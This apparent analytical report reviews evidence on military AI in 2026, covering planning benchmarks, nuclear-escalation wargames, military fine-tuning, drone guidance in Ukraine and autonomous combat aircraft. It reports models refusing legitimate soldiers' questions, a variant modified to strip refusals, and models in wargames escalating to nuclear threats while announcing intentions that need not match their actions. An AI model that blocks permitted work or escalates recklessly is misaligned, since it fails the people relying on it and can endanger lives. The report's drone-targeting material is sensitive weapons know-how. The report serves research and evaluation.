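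GenAI.mil handles sensitive but unclassified information, which excludes much of what war planners use. It began with Google's Gemini and added versions of ChatGPT and Grok in September 2026, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In May 2026, the department announced separate agreements to put AI from eight companies on its secret and top-secret networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic was not among them because of its dispute with the department. It was unclear at the time whether all eight had permission to start. Kahn said users would also need training against automation bias, the tendency to defer too readily to a machine.

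### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has compared AI tools with human planners. In 2025, it ran three experiments called DASH, in which teams of developers built software to help battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The second and third experiments measured how well the software generated courses of action, which are alternative plans for solving a problem.

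| Experiment | Problem | People | AI tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DASH-2 | Choose aircraft and weapons for given targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH-3 | Varied problems, such as protecting a drifting warship | About 19 minutes, with 48% of plans usable | Under a minute, with 97% of the best tool's plans usable |

The DASH-2 tools produced plans about 400 times as fast as the human staff, but some of the plans would not have worked, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The mistakes were subtle, in that a tool might, for example, choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* says the tools were as accurate as people. Both accounts can be true because the people made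 mistakes too.

Checking the plans could use up much of the time saved. An officer who spends two minutes on each of the ten plans would need 20 minutes, longer than the human staff took to write their three.

AI's apparent win in DASH-3 came under conditions that favoured the software. The organisers deliberately gave people problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of new material, including tables of missile and jammer performance, and people often forgot or misremembered it. The comparison also sets the best of six tools against the human participants as a group. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that none of the six was ready for operational use, and that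 generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

These results are weak evidence about off-the-shelf chatbots, because the teams in DASH-2 watched battle managers at work and then spent two weeks building small programs for this one task. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, which sounds more like software searching through combinations of aircraft and weapons than a language model writing plans. The Air Force did not name the companies in DASH-3, and it is unclear how much of the work, if any, language models did.

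The experiments fit the case for targeted investment better, because two improvements did not require a new frontier model. The company that scored 97% had cleaned up all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and converted the written guidance into a form its software could use. In DASH-2, a single change to one algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%.

### What general models leave out of a plan

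*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of general models. The team, mainly from Scale AI, tested 20 of them on mission analysis, the stage at which a staff works out what the problem is before anyone proposes a solution. Each of the ten fictional crises comes with ten to twelve documents, such as orders, intelligence summaries and legal annexes. Some documents are incomplete or contradict one another. The model has to turn them into a brief of up to 3,000 words.

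Planning experts wrote 1,257 requirements for the briefs, and another language model checks whether each brief meets them. Most requirements describe something the brief should contain, but about 12% describe a mistake it should avoid, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. An empty brief would therefore score about 12%, because it would make none of these mistakes. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62% of the requirements.

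Across the main group of 16 models, the briefs included 58% of the required points that a single document stated outright, 49% of those that needed facts from several documents, and 33% of those that the model had to infer. The models were good at repeating the limits on an operation but much worse at identifying what the commander still needed to find out and which decisions lay ahead.

A brief by Claude Opus 5 on a fictional crisis in Cuba illustrates both kinds of failure. The documents named seven partner governments, but the brief mentioned only "willing regional partners". It also listed the Cuban regime's weaknesses and called for releasing evidence that the regime had killed civilians, but it never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime's hold on power, which was the idea behind the operation.

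Those passages contain no false statements, which makes fluent plans hard to score. At least 60% of the failures on required points were plain omissions, while under 2% involved incorrect or unsupported statements. A reader who checks only what a plan says will therefore miss most of its faults.

A checklist solves part of this problem, but someone has to decide how much each item matters. MA-Bench gives a critically important point a weight of 9, an important one 5 and a useful detail 2, and deducts 5 or 9 for a listed mistake. The score is:

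S = (weight of required points included − weight of mistakes made) / weight of all required points

Suppose the required points in one crisis add up to 600. A brief that earns 360 of them but makes two critical mistakes scores (360 − 18) / 600 = 0.57, instead of 0.60 without them. In a real operation, either mistake might ruin the plan. The models made three to five listed mistakes per brief on average, about two of them critical, so models with similar scores could differ greatly in how dangerous their plans would be.

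Experts also disagree about what counts as good. Four qualified planners graded the same 190 items and split evenly on 26. The grading model agreed with the majority on 78% of the rest, though it was less reliable on mistakes than on omissions. Judges from two other companies ranked the models in much the same order, so the ranking does not depend heavily on the choice of judge.

The study's largest gap is the lack of human-written briefs, which take a planning team a week or more to write. Without them, the study can't show whether a real staff would score above or below 62%. A higher score may not even mean a better overall analysis, because no expert rated whole briefs against the original documents.

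General scaling seems to help with this work, but unevenly. The stronger model beat the weaker one in three of four families; Opus 5, for example, led Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.12. In the fourth family, Google's Gemini, the two models tied. More computing time for reasoning changed a model's score by at most 0.08, in no consistent direction. GPT-6 Astra, which is outstanding at hacking, ranked fifth for the points it covered, although it made the fewest listed mistakes. Skill at tasks that a program can check, such as hacking, apparently doesn't carry over fully to planning.

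### Advice in a crisis

A staff can produce a competent analysis and still give reckless advice. Researchers have tested models for this by asking them to act as national leaders or as leaders' advisers. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies from 2024. In one, most models escalated conflicts between invented countries, often suddenly. In the other, a wargame about the United States and China, models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

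Newer models have not shown consistent restraint either. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear attack. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and the opponent could not tell that it was accidental.

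In 21 games, no model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. Under pressure, they at most reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and a few games included strategic nuclear attacks. GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games but won three-quarters of those with a deadline, where it was far more willing to escalate. A ministry that tested it only without deadlines would have badly underestimated how readily it would escalate under time pressure.

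Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and Scale AI, used a simpler design on a much larger scale. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to choose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The share of nuclear answers ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers.

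The two studies' results appear to conflict on whether models respect the taboo on nuclear use. The format may explain the difference, since a player in Payne's simulation might face a deteriorating position for 15 turns, while a model in the other study answers a single question. But the studies also tested different models, and 21 games are too few to establish how often any model would use nuclear weapons.

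Inconsistency may be the more serious problem for a commander. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. On 24% of the questions, the same model gave a nuclear answer in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Consistent models are not necessarily cautious, since Gemini was the most consistent and also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

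Small changes to a question can make models more or less cautious. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear answers by 4 to 8 percentage points for three of the eight models. A one-sentence instruction to be cautious had the opposite effect in the counter-study that the Council on Foreign Relations describes. An officer's alarming description of a crisis may therefore make a model less cautious.

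These tests can't establish which advice is right, because Jensen and colleagues had no correct answers or human answers to compare with the models' answers. Some differences in the advice given to each country may also reflect real policy. For example, models that advised China often cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The multiple-choice questions also exclude options such as asking for more intelligence or consulting allies. The results are good evidence that a force should test a model repeatedly before relying on its advice, but weak evidence about what would happen if a human leader read that advice alongside other advice.

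### Military knowledge on a laptop

An army might hope to improve on general models by training one on its own doctrine. EdgeRunner AI, an American company, used language models to turn military documents and websites into 1.6 million questions and answers, then fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, on them (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025, *EdgeRunner 20B*). The company compared the result with GPT-5, which was among the best models in the world at the time, on four sets of questions with answers based on official publications.

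Both models have adjustable reasoning effort. The table gives the winner at each level, or a tie where the difference was not statistically significant.

| Subject | Questions | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Combat arms, mainly infantry | 180 | Tie | Tie | EdgeRunner |
| Combat medicine | 446 | Tie | Tie | GPT-5 |
| Cyber operations | 142 | Tie | Tie | Tie |
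| General military knowledge | 5,000 | GPT-5 | EdgeRunner | EdgeRunner |

The company calls this "parity", which is too strong. Three of the tests had so few questions that a tie often means only that the test was too small to find a difference. At medium effort, EdgeRunner made 32% more errors than GPT-5 on combat medicine, and the result still counted as a tie. The figures also only compare the two models, so outsiders can't tell whether either got most of the medical questions right. The most convincing result is on general military knowledge, where EdgeRunner made about 5% fewer errors than GPT-5 at medium effort.

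All the authors work for the company that sells the model. They keep the questions private for security reasons, but invite American service members and officials to audit the questions. Another language model graded the answers. Three of the four question sets also came from an adapted version of the process that produced the training material. The company removed close duplicates, but its model may still have had an advantage on questions of that style.

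The main comparison is with GPT-5 rather than the untuned gpt-oss-20b, so it does not show how much the military training added. To show that, the company would have to publish scores for the tuned and untuned models on the same questions. The training plausibly helped, because doctrine contains many details that a small model is unlikely to retain from web text. But an officer can also give a general model the relevant manual, as the Air Force gave the DASH-3 tools their briefing material. Training matters most when nobody knows which manual to look in or there is no time to look.

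Running on a laptop is a clearer benefit, though it comes from the model's size and not from the military training. The company measured gpt-oss-20b at 23 tokens a second on a MacBook Air and 95 on a more powerful MacBook Pro. A unit can therefore use such a model after losing its connection to a data centre, and keep classified questions on its own machine. The product is a good example of targeted work that depends on a general model, since OpenAI paid for the pretraining and published the parameters, and EdgeRunner added the military material.

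Fine-tuning can also make a model worse. The company did more than 40 full training runs. The worst one it describes in detail changed the model's parameters in much larger steps, and produced a model that made about six times as many errors on infantry questions as the final version. An army without experienced engineers could easily spend money making a good model worse.

### Refusals

A model may refuse to answer a military question even when it is able to. Civilian developers train their models to avoid helping with violence, but soldiers have legitimate reasons to ask about explosives or terrorist tactics. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, another paper from EdgeRunner AI, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones on 221 questions written by US Army veterans.

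| Model | Questions answered |
| --- | --- |
| EdgeRunner 20B, modified to remove refusals | 69.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0% |
| EdgeRunner 20B | 3.0% |

The last two rows show that training a model on military documents does not by itself make it refuse less often. EdgeRunner 20B refused about as often as the civilian model it came from. A separate modification to remove refusals raised its answer rate by 66.5 points, but its performance on other military tasks fell by an average of 2%.

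The veterans deliberately chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so GPT-5.2 won't refuse 95% of a staff officer's questions about fuel supplies. The test also doesn't measure whether the answers are correct. Developers can relax the restrictions for government customers, and the refusal rates for public versions would then not apply. Refusals are an obstacle, but developers could remove much of it without any advance in military AI.

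A military model should also refuse some requests. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tested 21 commercial models on 519 prompts about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, and found "critical gaps". A model should explain to a soldier how to recognise a roadside bomb, but it should not help plan an unlawful attack. A simple count of refusals treats answers to both requests as equally good.

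### Whether military training improves judgement

Better knowledge and fewer refusals don't necessarily produce better plans. EdgeRunner's test questions have answers in official publications, and the company describes its aim as "knowledge injection, rather than reasoning improvements". When it added artificially generated examples of reasoning to the training data, the results got worse.

*Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) makes much bolder claims for a model trained on 336 military publications and on campaigns from 1900 to 2026. A panel of 47 strategists gave the model's work 8.4 out of 10. Reportedly, its forecasts of world events a year ahead were 73% accurate and it beat human experts on several measures. These are the developers' own figures. The paper appeared in January 2026, so any year-ahead forecast it could score was about earlier events, which the training data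 may have included. Without independent tests, these results are not good evidence that training on doctrine gives a model better strategic judgement.

MA-Bench would be a fairer test. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues have published its scenarios, requirements and scoring software, so researchers could run gpt-oss-20b and EdgeRunner 20B on the same ten crises. If military training improved EdgeRunner's judgement, it should include more of the points that a planner has to infer. If training improved only its knowledge, the gain should be small, because the documents already supply the facts about each crisis.

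A defence ministry could also use such requirements for training. A language model can check whether a plan identifies a particular risk or decision, and training can reward the planning model for including it. General models already make about a third of the required inferences, so training would have some successes to reward. The ministry would need many more than ten crises, and planners would have to write the requirements for each one. Even then, the model might learn to produce long lists of risks that satisfy the checklist without understanding which matter most.

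On this evidence, military training probably adds to a model's knowledge, and it can make laptop-sized models more useful. Removing refusals takes separate work. Military training has not been shown to give models better judgement, and the general models that armies already use have a lot of room for improvement there.

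## Drones, aircraft and other weapons

Drones and similar weapons provide the strongest evidence for targeted investment, because the AI that steers them consists mostly of small, purpose-built models that engineers adapted to the war in Ukraine. Staff officers work mostly with text, but a drone has to process camera images, wind and motor speeds, often on a computer that costs under $100.

### From camera to target

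The most common strike drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft whose pilot wears a headset showing live video from its camera. Most FPV missions fail. Portable jammers block radio signals within 200–300 metres of valuable equipment, hills and buildings cut the link, and the signal may lag by two to three seconds, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. During a two-second lag, a truck travelling at 40 km/h moves more than 20 metres. Developers have therefore moved control of the last part of the flight onto the drone.

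A detector recognises targets by drawing a box around anything in each video frame that resembles a vehicle in its training images, then tracking that object from frame to frame. CSIS reports that such systems used to work from about 300 metres away and now work from an average of 1 km away in combat.

In many systems the pilot still chooses the target, as with pixel-lock software. In TFL-1, a guidance module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, one algorithm then tracks the target, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. The module takes over for roughly the last 500 metres. If jamming cuts the pilot's link to the drone earlier, a cruise mode keeps it on its path until the pilot regains control.

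Steering towards a locked target doesn't require machine learning. Guided missiles have long used a rule called proportional navigation:

a = N × V × ω

Here a is the sideways acceleration, V is the speed at which the weapon closes on the target, ω is the rate at which the direction to the target turns, and N is a constant, usually between 3 and 5. If the direction stays constant, the weapon is on a collision course and flies straight. With N at 3 and a closing speed of 22 metres per second, a target that drifts across the view by 2 degrees a second requires a sideways acceleration of about 2.3 m/s². Drone developers may use other rules, but all of these rules need the vision system to supply the direction to the target.

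Steckler notes that American weapons had target recognition, terminal guidance and backup navigation decades ago, and that the biggest change is how cheaply and widely armies now use these capabilities.

Long-range drones also have to find their way when jammers block GPS. Motion sensors let a drone estimate its position from its own accelerations and turns, but the errors accumulate. If the estimate drifts by 1% of the distance flown, the drone will be 5 km off after 500 km. Software can correct the estimate by matching roads, rivers and the shape of the land in the camera's images against stored satellite images, as the Ukrainian defence ministry explained to Euromaidan Press.

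This works best from high altitude, where the drone's view resembles a satellite's. Steckler says it struggles in poor visibility and where the ground changes quickly, and that low-flying FPV drones have no equivalent set of reference images. People also still do much of the work. The Lyutyi drone reportedly accounts for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, yet CSIS found that operators mainly controlled its final approach manually.

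### What fits on a small drone

A drone flying at 80 km/h covers 22 metres every second, so slow target recognition may be useless. DroneXL (2026) reports that The Fourth Law built its target recognition on YOLO ("you only look once"), an open-source family of object detectors. On an ordinary processor, the smallest YOLO26 model takes 39 milliseconds to process an image, during which the drone moves 0.9 metres. A large one takes 286 milliseconds, during which the drone moves 6.4 metres. If a reasoning model took five seconds to answer, the drone would move 110 metres.

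A faster chip would shorten the delay, but it would also add weight and drain the battery that turns the propellers. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* finds that models are easier to put on drones when the models' tasks are specific, predictable and need little processing power or memory.

Steckler reports a gap of roughly 30% between onboard detectors and their laboratory versions. The figure goes back to *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution*, a review by Sapkota and Karkee (2025). In the review's September 2026 version, the smallest model in the new YOLO27 generation has 3 million parameters and scores 42.3, which is 30% below the 60.4 scored by the largest, with 72 million. Both scores are preliminary results on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, so the comparison is between small and large models on a civilian test and involves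 no drones.

The score also measures something stricter than finding the target. It depends partly on how well the detector's box matches the correct one:

overlap = area that both boxes share / total area that the boxes cover

Testers score the detector at ten overlap requirements, from 50% to 95%, and average the results. Suppose a truck fills a box 6 metres long and 3 metres high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 1 metre too far forward. The two boxes share 15 of the 21 square metres they cover together, an overlap of 71%, so the detection passes five of the ten requirements. A drone aiming at the centre of the detector's box would still hit the truck. So a 30% lower score need not mean 30% fewer hits, though smoke, nets and decoys could make the loss in combat much larger than in the test.

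Small detectors are also improving without getting much bigger. Sapkota and Karkee give these scores for the smallest model in each generation:

| Generation | Year | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv5 | 2020 | 34.3 |
| YOLOv8 | 2023 | 37.3 |
| YOLO11 | 2024 | 39.5 |
| YOLO26 | 2025 | 39.8 |
| YOLO27 | 2026 | 42.3 |

The gains came mainly from better designs and training methods. Progress is slow, which fits Steckler's view that these detectors have roughly plateaued, but the newest generation suggests they can still improve somewhat.

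### A $300 module and an 80% hit rate

Steckler also writes that The Fourth Law provides AI guidance modules at $300 per drone. His source, Ukraine's Arms Monitor, gives that price for a different product. That product helps the pilots of interceptor drones spot Shahed attack drones by outlining them in a thermal image, but the pilots still fly the interceptors themselves.

FPV drones cost $300–400 each, according to Just Security. TFL-1, a module that steers the drone, adds only 10–20% to the price of a drone. The Fourth Law's own drone costs about $480 with TFL-1 installed, which implies $44–80 for the module. CSIS gives a similar range of $50–100. If the module adds 20% to the price, it pays for itself by raising the number of hits by a fifth.

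Steckler's review reports that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. The figures come from the CSIS study, which draws on dozens of interviews with drone makers and Ukrainian officials. Several interviewees agreed on the figures, but they are estimates, not trial results.

A Ukrainian official had already predicted the 80% figure in 2024, before the study, according to The Christian Science Monitor. The Fourth Law now claims the same figure for its TFL-1 module in combat. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reports that the module's first ten test launches all hit their targets.

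| Drones and pilots | Success rate | Who gave the figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New pilots, 2024 | As low as 10% | Official quoted by The Christian Science Monitor |
| Most units, 2024 | 30–50% | The same official |
| Most cheap FPV missions | 10–15% | Operators interviewed by CSIS |
| Highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | Operators interviewed by CSIS |
| Drones with AI navigation | 70–80% | Soldiers and companies interviewed by CSIS |
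| Drones with TFL-1 | About 80% | The manufacturer, in Ukraine's Arms Monitor |

The gain depends heavily on the starting hit rate. Going from 15% to 75% is a fivefold improvement, but a skilled pilot who already hits 40% of the time would gain less than twofold. CSIS itself describes the gain as three- to fourfold, which fits only the upper end of its range of starting rates. The Fourth Law claims a two- to fourfold gain.

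It is also unclear how guidance in the last 500 metres could achieve so much by itself. A drone has to get there first:

success rate = share that reach the final approach × share of those that hit

If 85% of drones reach the final approach and pilots hit with 18% of those, the success rate is 15%. Raising that 18% to 90% increases the success rate to 77%. But if gunfire, faults and earlier jamming stop 60% of the drones on the way, the success rate can't exceed 40% even with perfect guidance. A success rate of 70–80% is plausible where jammers around the target are the main problem, but much less plausible elsewhere. CSIS adds that a "hit" may mean landing within a reasonable radius of the target, which can leave a tank damaged but not destroyed.

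Guidance clearly helps some pilots. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), one said that a 20 km strike on what appeared to be a tank would have been impossible without it. Measuring the average gain would require the same pilots to fly similar missions with and without the module. Ukraine's defence ministry has run large trials in which each drone had to fly 2 km and pick out a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. If trials like these included a control group, their results could replace the estimates.

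Even a very useful module helps an army only once most of its drones have one. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. According to Breaking Defense (2025), Kateryna Bondar estimated that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 drone purchases to have AI guidance. In August 2026, Steckler found that most FPV drones were still only as effective as their pilots.

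Even so, the use of AI guidance is growing quickly. In September 2026, the ministry said that AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold that year. Verified drone strikes overall rose about 2.4-fold between January and September, based on monthly figures in UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck more* (2026). If the two counts cover about the same period, the share of strikes that used AI guidance roughly quadrupled.

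### Military data and civilian vision software

These drones could keep improving without better frontier models, and Ukraine has put a lot of work into the footage used to train them. A defence ministry team called Avengers set common rules for labelling images and built a separate test set that includes tanks under camouflage and anti-drone nets. The team also lets approved companies train their models on parts of the footage without taking the data away.

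The team found that several small models, each trained for one kind of footage, were much more accurate than a single comprehensive model. This supports the claim that narrow models do better at narrow tasks, but CSIS gives no scores, and the team did not compare its models with a frontier model.

The same approach works for sound. Zvook, a network of microphones that listens for incoming drones and missiles, costs about $500 per station. When a new weapon appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train its model, and a larger language model would not add to those recordings. The team then updates every station remotely.

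But these weapons were built on civilian AI made for narrow tasks, which is neither general scaling nor targeted military investment. YOLO comes from open, civilian research. The company that supplied Zvook's AI used to generate voices for Hollywood. Skydio, an American drone maker, first developed its tracking software in 2014 to follow athletes, and later adapted it to find military vehicles. Armies added the data, testing and integration.

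Ukraine and Russia both now use drones that look for targets themselves. Teslova (2026) reports in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards an area more than 100 miles away and leave them to find Russian vehicles. Their developers trained them on thousands of hours of war footage. Russia uses AI on its Molniya and Geran drones, but the analyst Rob Lee says its target recognition still makes a significant number of errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026). According to The AI Policy Podcast's *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar*, Bondar claims that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous system in combat.

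These errors are one reason to keep an operator involved. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a drone sent 200 km on its own could malfunction on the way and threaten friendly troops or civilians. More labelled images can reduce misidentification, but someone still has to decide where such a drone may search.

### Learning to dogfight

Developers train neural networks to dogfight using reinforcement learning in a simulator, because nobody can label the right stick movement for every moment of a fight the way people label trucks in pictures. The network receives the positions, speeds and angles of both aircraft and outputs control movements. It gains points for getting the opponent into its firing zone and loses them for being shot or crashing.

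DARPA, the US Department of Defense's advanced research agency, tested AI programs for air combat in its AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020. Eight teams entered, and Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin in the final. Its program then defeated an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in the simulator.

The conditions favoured the software. It always had its opponent's exact position, the aircraft had only guns, and the software could take head-on shots that safety rules forbid in real training. Still, it showed this skill more than two years before ChatGPT was released, so the skill can't have come from the later growth of language models.

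DARPA and the Air Force then moved the method to the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board. AI programs flew it in December 2022 and fought a crewed F-16 in September 2023. Over 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. This shows how much engineering can remain after AI programs have learned a skill and won in simulation. The Air Force did not say which aircraft won the fights in the air.

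The programme for buying such aircraft has the more modest aim of fielding collaborative combat aircraft, which are uncrewed jets that fly alongside fighters under human direction. The Air Force has two models, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, and wants 500 aircraft ready for combat by 2032.

In February 2026, the Air Force announced that outside companies' autonomy software now worked on both of its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) prototypes through a common, government-owned interface. Air Force Times' *US Air Force’s CCA program advances with auto-flying software integration* (2026) reports that one of them, the YFQ-42A, followed commands from a person on the ground for more than four hours. If the interface works as intended, the Air Force can replace the software without replacing the aircraft. A better algorithm could then spread quickly, regardless of who funded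 its development.

Tests became more realistic during the year. In a July exercise, crews practised refuelling and relaunching the YFQ-44A and loaded inert missiles (Military Embedded Systems, *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise*, 2026). The US Air Force also planned to test the drones alongside crewed aircraft in the Emerald Flag exercise (Trevithick, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*, 2026). By December the YFQ-42A had launched an AIM-120 air-to-air missile from its internal bay (Singsit, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*, 2026).

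These are mostly achievements in engineering and integration. Launching a missile shows that the aircraft can carry and release it, but is little evidence of how well the software performs in combat.

An October test is more relevant to autonomy. An F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A broad instructions, and its software worked out the manoeuvres and carried out simulated combat tasks, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. The jets have production contracts, but in 2026 their autonomy was still being tested in flight and in simulated fights.

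### When military money buys too little

The Department of Defense's Replicator programme fell well short of its goal despite having money, a deadline and strong support from senior leaders. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced it in August 2023. It aimed to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years, on a budget of about $1 billion. By the deadline it had delivered hundreds.

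The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that some of the chosen systems were unreliable and others were too expensive or too slow to make in the numbers required. The department also had trouble finding software that could coordinate large numbers of drones from different manufacturers. A new group took over the work.

Better AI might have helped with the coordination software, but it would not have made an expensive drone cheap. Replicator clearly failed to deliver on time the capability the ministry paid for. It may have sped up later programmes, though, so not all of the money was necessarily wasted.

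Skydio's older X2 drone failed for a different reason. The company designed it to American military requirements from the early 2010s, when forces in Iraq and Afghanistan faced little jamming. Its radio used fixed frequencies, so Russian jammers made it unreliable in Ukraine. Between 2022 and 2024, Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times and developed a much better drone, the X10D, which they designed mainly for commercial and public-safety customers. Regular contact with the people fighting in Ukraine helped most in developing the new drone.

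### General models that control machines

The evidence so far does little to show whether general models could do these jobs in future. Weapons could use them in several ways, most of which do not require putting a frontier model on a small drone.

| Use of a general model | Where it would run | Status in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing a robot's movements from images and instructions | On the robot or in a data centre | Mostly simulations and demonstrations |
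| Turning a commander's words into orders for a group of drones | At a ground station | Prize contest and demonstrations |
| Writing software for drones and missiles | In an office | Probably in use, with no public measure of the gain |

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, is an early example. Its developers took models already trained on images and text from the web and trained them further on recordings of robot arms, with each movement written as a series of tokens. RT-2 could then predict the next movement much as a language model predicts the next word.

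In unfamiliar situations, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which had much less web training. Knowledge from web pages helped a machine act on objects that its robot training did not include. The case for general scaling depends on this kind of transfer.

But RT-2 learned no new ways to move from the web, though it did learn about objects. Its largest version also ran in a data centre and chose only one to three movements a second, far fewer than a drone needs to chase a truck. To get around this, a general model could decide every few seconds which vehicle to follow while a small tracker steers.

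Directing a group of drones is easier for a language model, because the model can run on the ground and take a few seconds to answer. A commander might say, "Watch the three road junctions north of the village and keep two drones in reserve." The model turns this into a list of places, tasks and numbers. Ordinary planning software then assigns the drones and calculates their routes, and the autopilots fly them. A program can check that every location is inside the permitted area, and the commander can confirm the plan before any drone moves.

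The Department of Defense launched a $100 million prize contest for this kind of software in January 2026. Bloomberg reported in February that OpenAI's role in one entry was limited to turning spoken orders into digital instructions.

Getting the drones to work together under jamming is harder than translating orders, and even a perfect translation would not solve it. The Fourth Law told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that people overuse the word "swarm" and that many supposed swarms have only basic coordination. Steckler says they still operate under at least one pilot's control. A fixed menu of orders might also replace the language model, as it could for the F-22 pilot directing a YFQ-44A.

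Coding models may already be making a larger difference, since weapons developers very likely use the same coding tools as other programmers. A new weapon can require a lot of software work. The X-62A involved 100,000 lines of changes, and The Fourth Law needed a large team and nearly a year to prepare TFL-1 for mass production.

As with other weapons research, these tools speed up only part of the work. ZIR System, another Ukrainian company, needs between several weeks and a month to fit its targeting kit to a new type of drone. If programming takes ten days of a 30-day job and a coding model makes that part five times as fast, the job still takes 22 days, because the other 20 are spent on cameras, wiring, weight and test flights.

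### Could a general model fit on a drone?

Engineers can shrink a model by storing each parameter less precisely. A model with 7 billion parameters needs 14 gigabytes of memory at the usual 16 bits per parameter, but 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. The loss in skill can be small. The 4-bit version of OpenVLA, an open-weight model of that size for controlling robots, did about as well as the original on the tasks its developers tested in 2024.

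The model would fit into memory but run too slowly. To produce each token, the computer must read nearly all the parameters. The Raspberry Pi 5, the small computer in The Fourth Law's bombing module, can read about 17 gigabytes a second at best, so the 3.5-gigabyte model would produce no more than five tokens a second. A ten-token answer would take at least two seconds, and a drone at 80 km/h flies 44 metres in that time.

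Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin reads memory at about 200 gigabytes a second and could cut that to under 0.2 seconds. But it costs several times as much as an FPV drone and can draw up to 60 watts, which is hard to justify for a single-use weapon but reasonable for a large reusable drone. An uncrewed fighter such as the YFQ-44A could carry a much bigger computer, so reliability is likely to be a greater obstacle there than size.

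For the cheapest drones, it may make more sense to keep the general model on the ground and have it label footage for training a 3-million-parameter detector. This works only if the general model can recognise the vehicles and distinguish them from decoys. The public web may contain much of the data it needs to learn this, since ZIR System trained its targeting software on open-source data.

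## What each route costs, and what withholding frontier models would stop

Adapting a general model to a weapon costs very little compared with building the model, and armed forces pay for almost none of the building. Tom's Hardware reported after first-quarter results that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. The US Department of Defense's request for AI and autonomy that year is usually given as $13.4 billion, less than 2% of that amount.

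### What the money buys

Only part of the $13.4 billion is for AI. The Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (2025) labels it "Autonomous & Remotely Operated Systems", and it makes up 1.4% of the department's $961.6 billion request. DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech* reports a defence official's breakdown: $9.4 billion for aircraft, $1.7 billion for vessels on the water, $734 million for underwater systems, $210 million for ground vehicles, and $1.2 billion for the autonomy software that connects them. Much of the money therefore goes on engines, airframes and hulls. *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* (Sherman, 2025) reports that the money is also spread across hundreds of programmes, which makes it hard to tell how much goes on AI.

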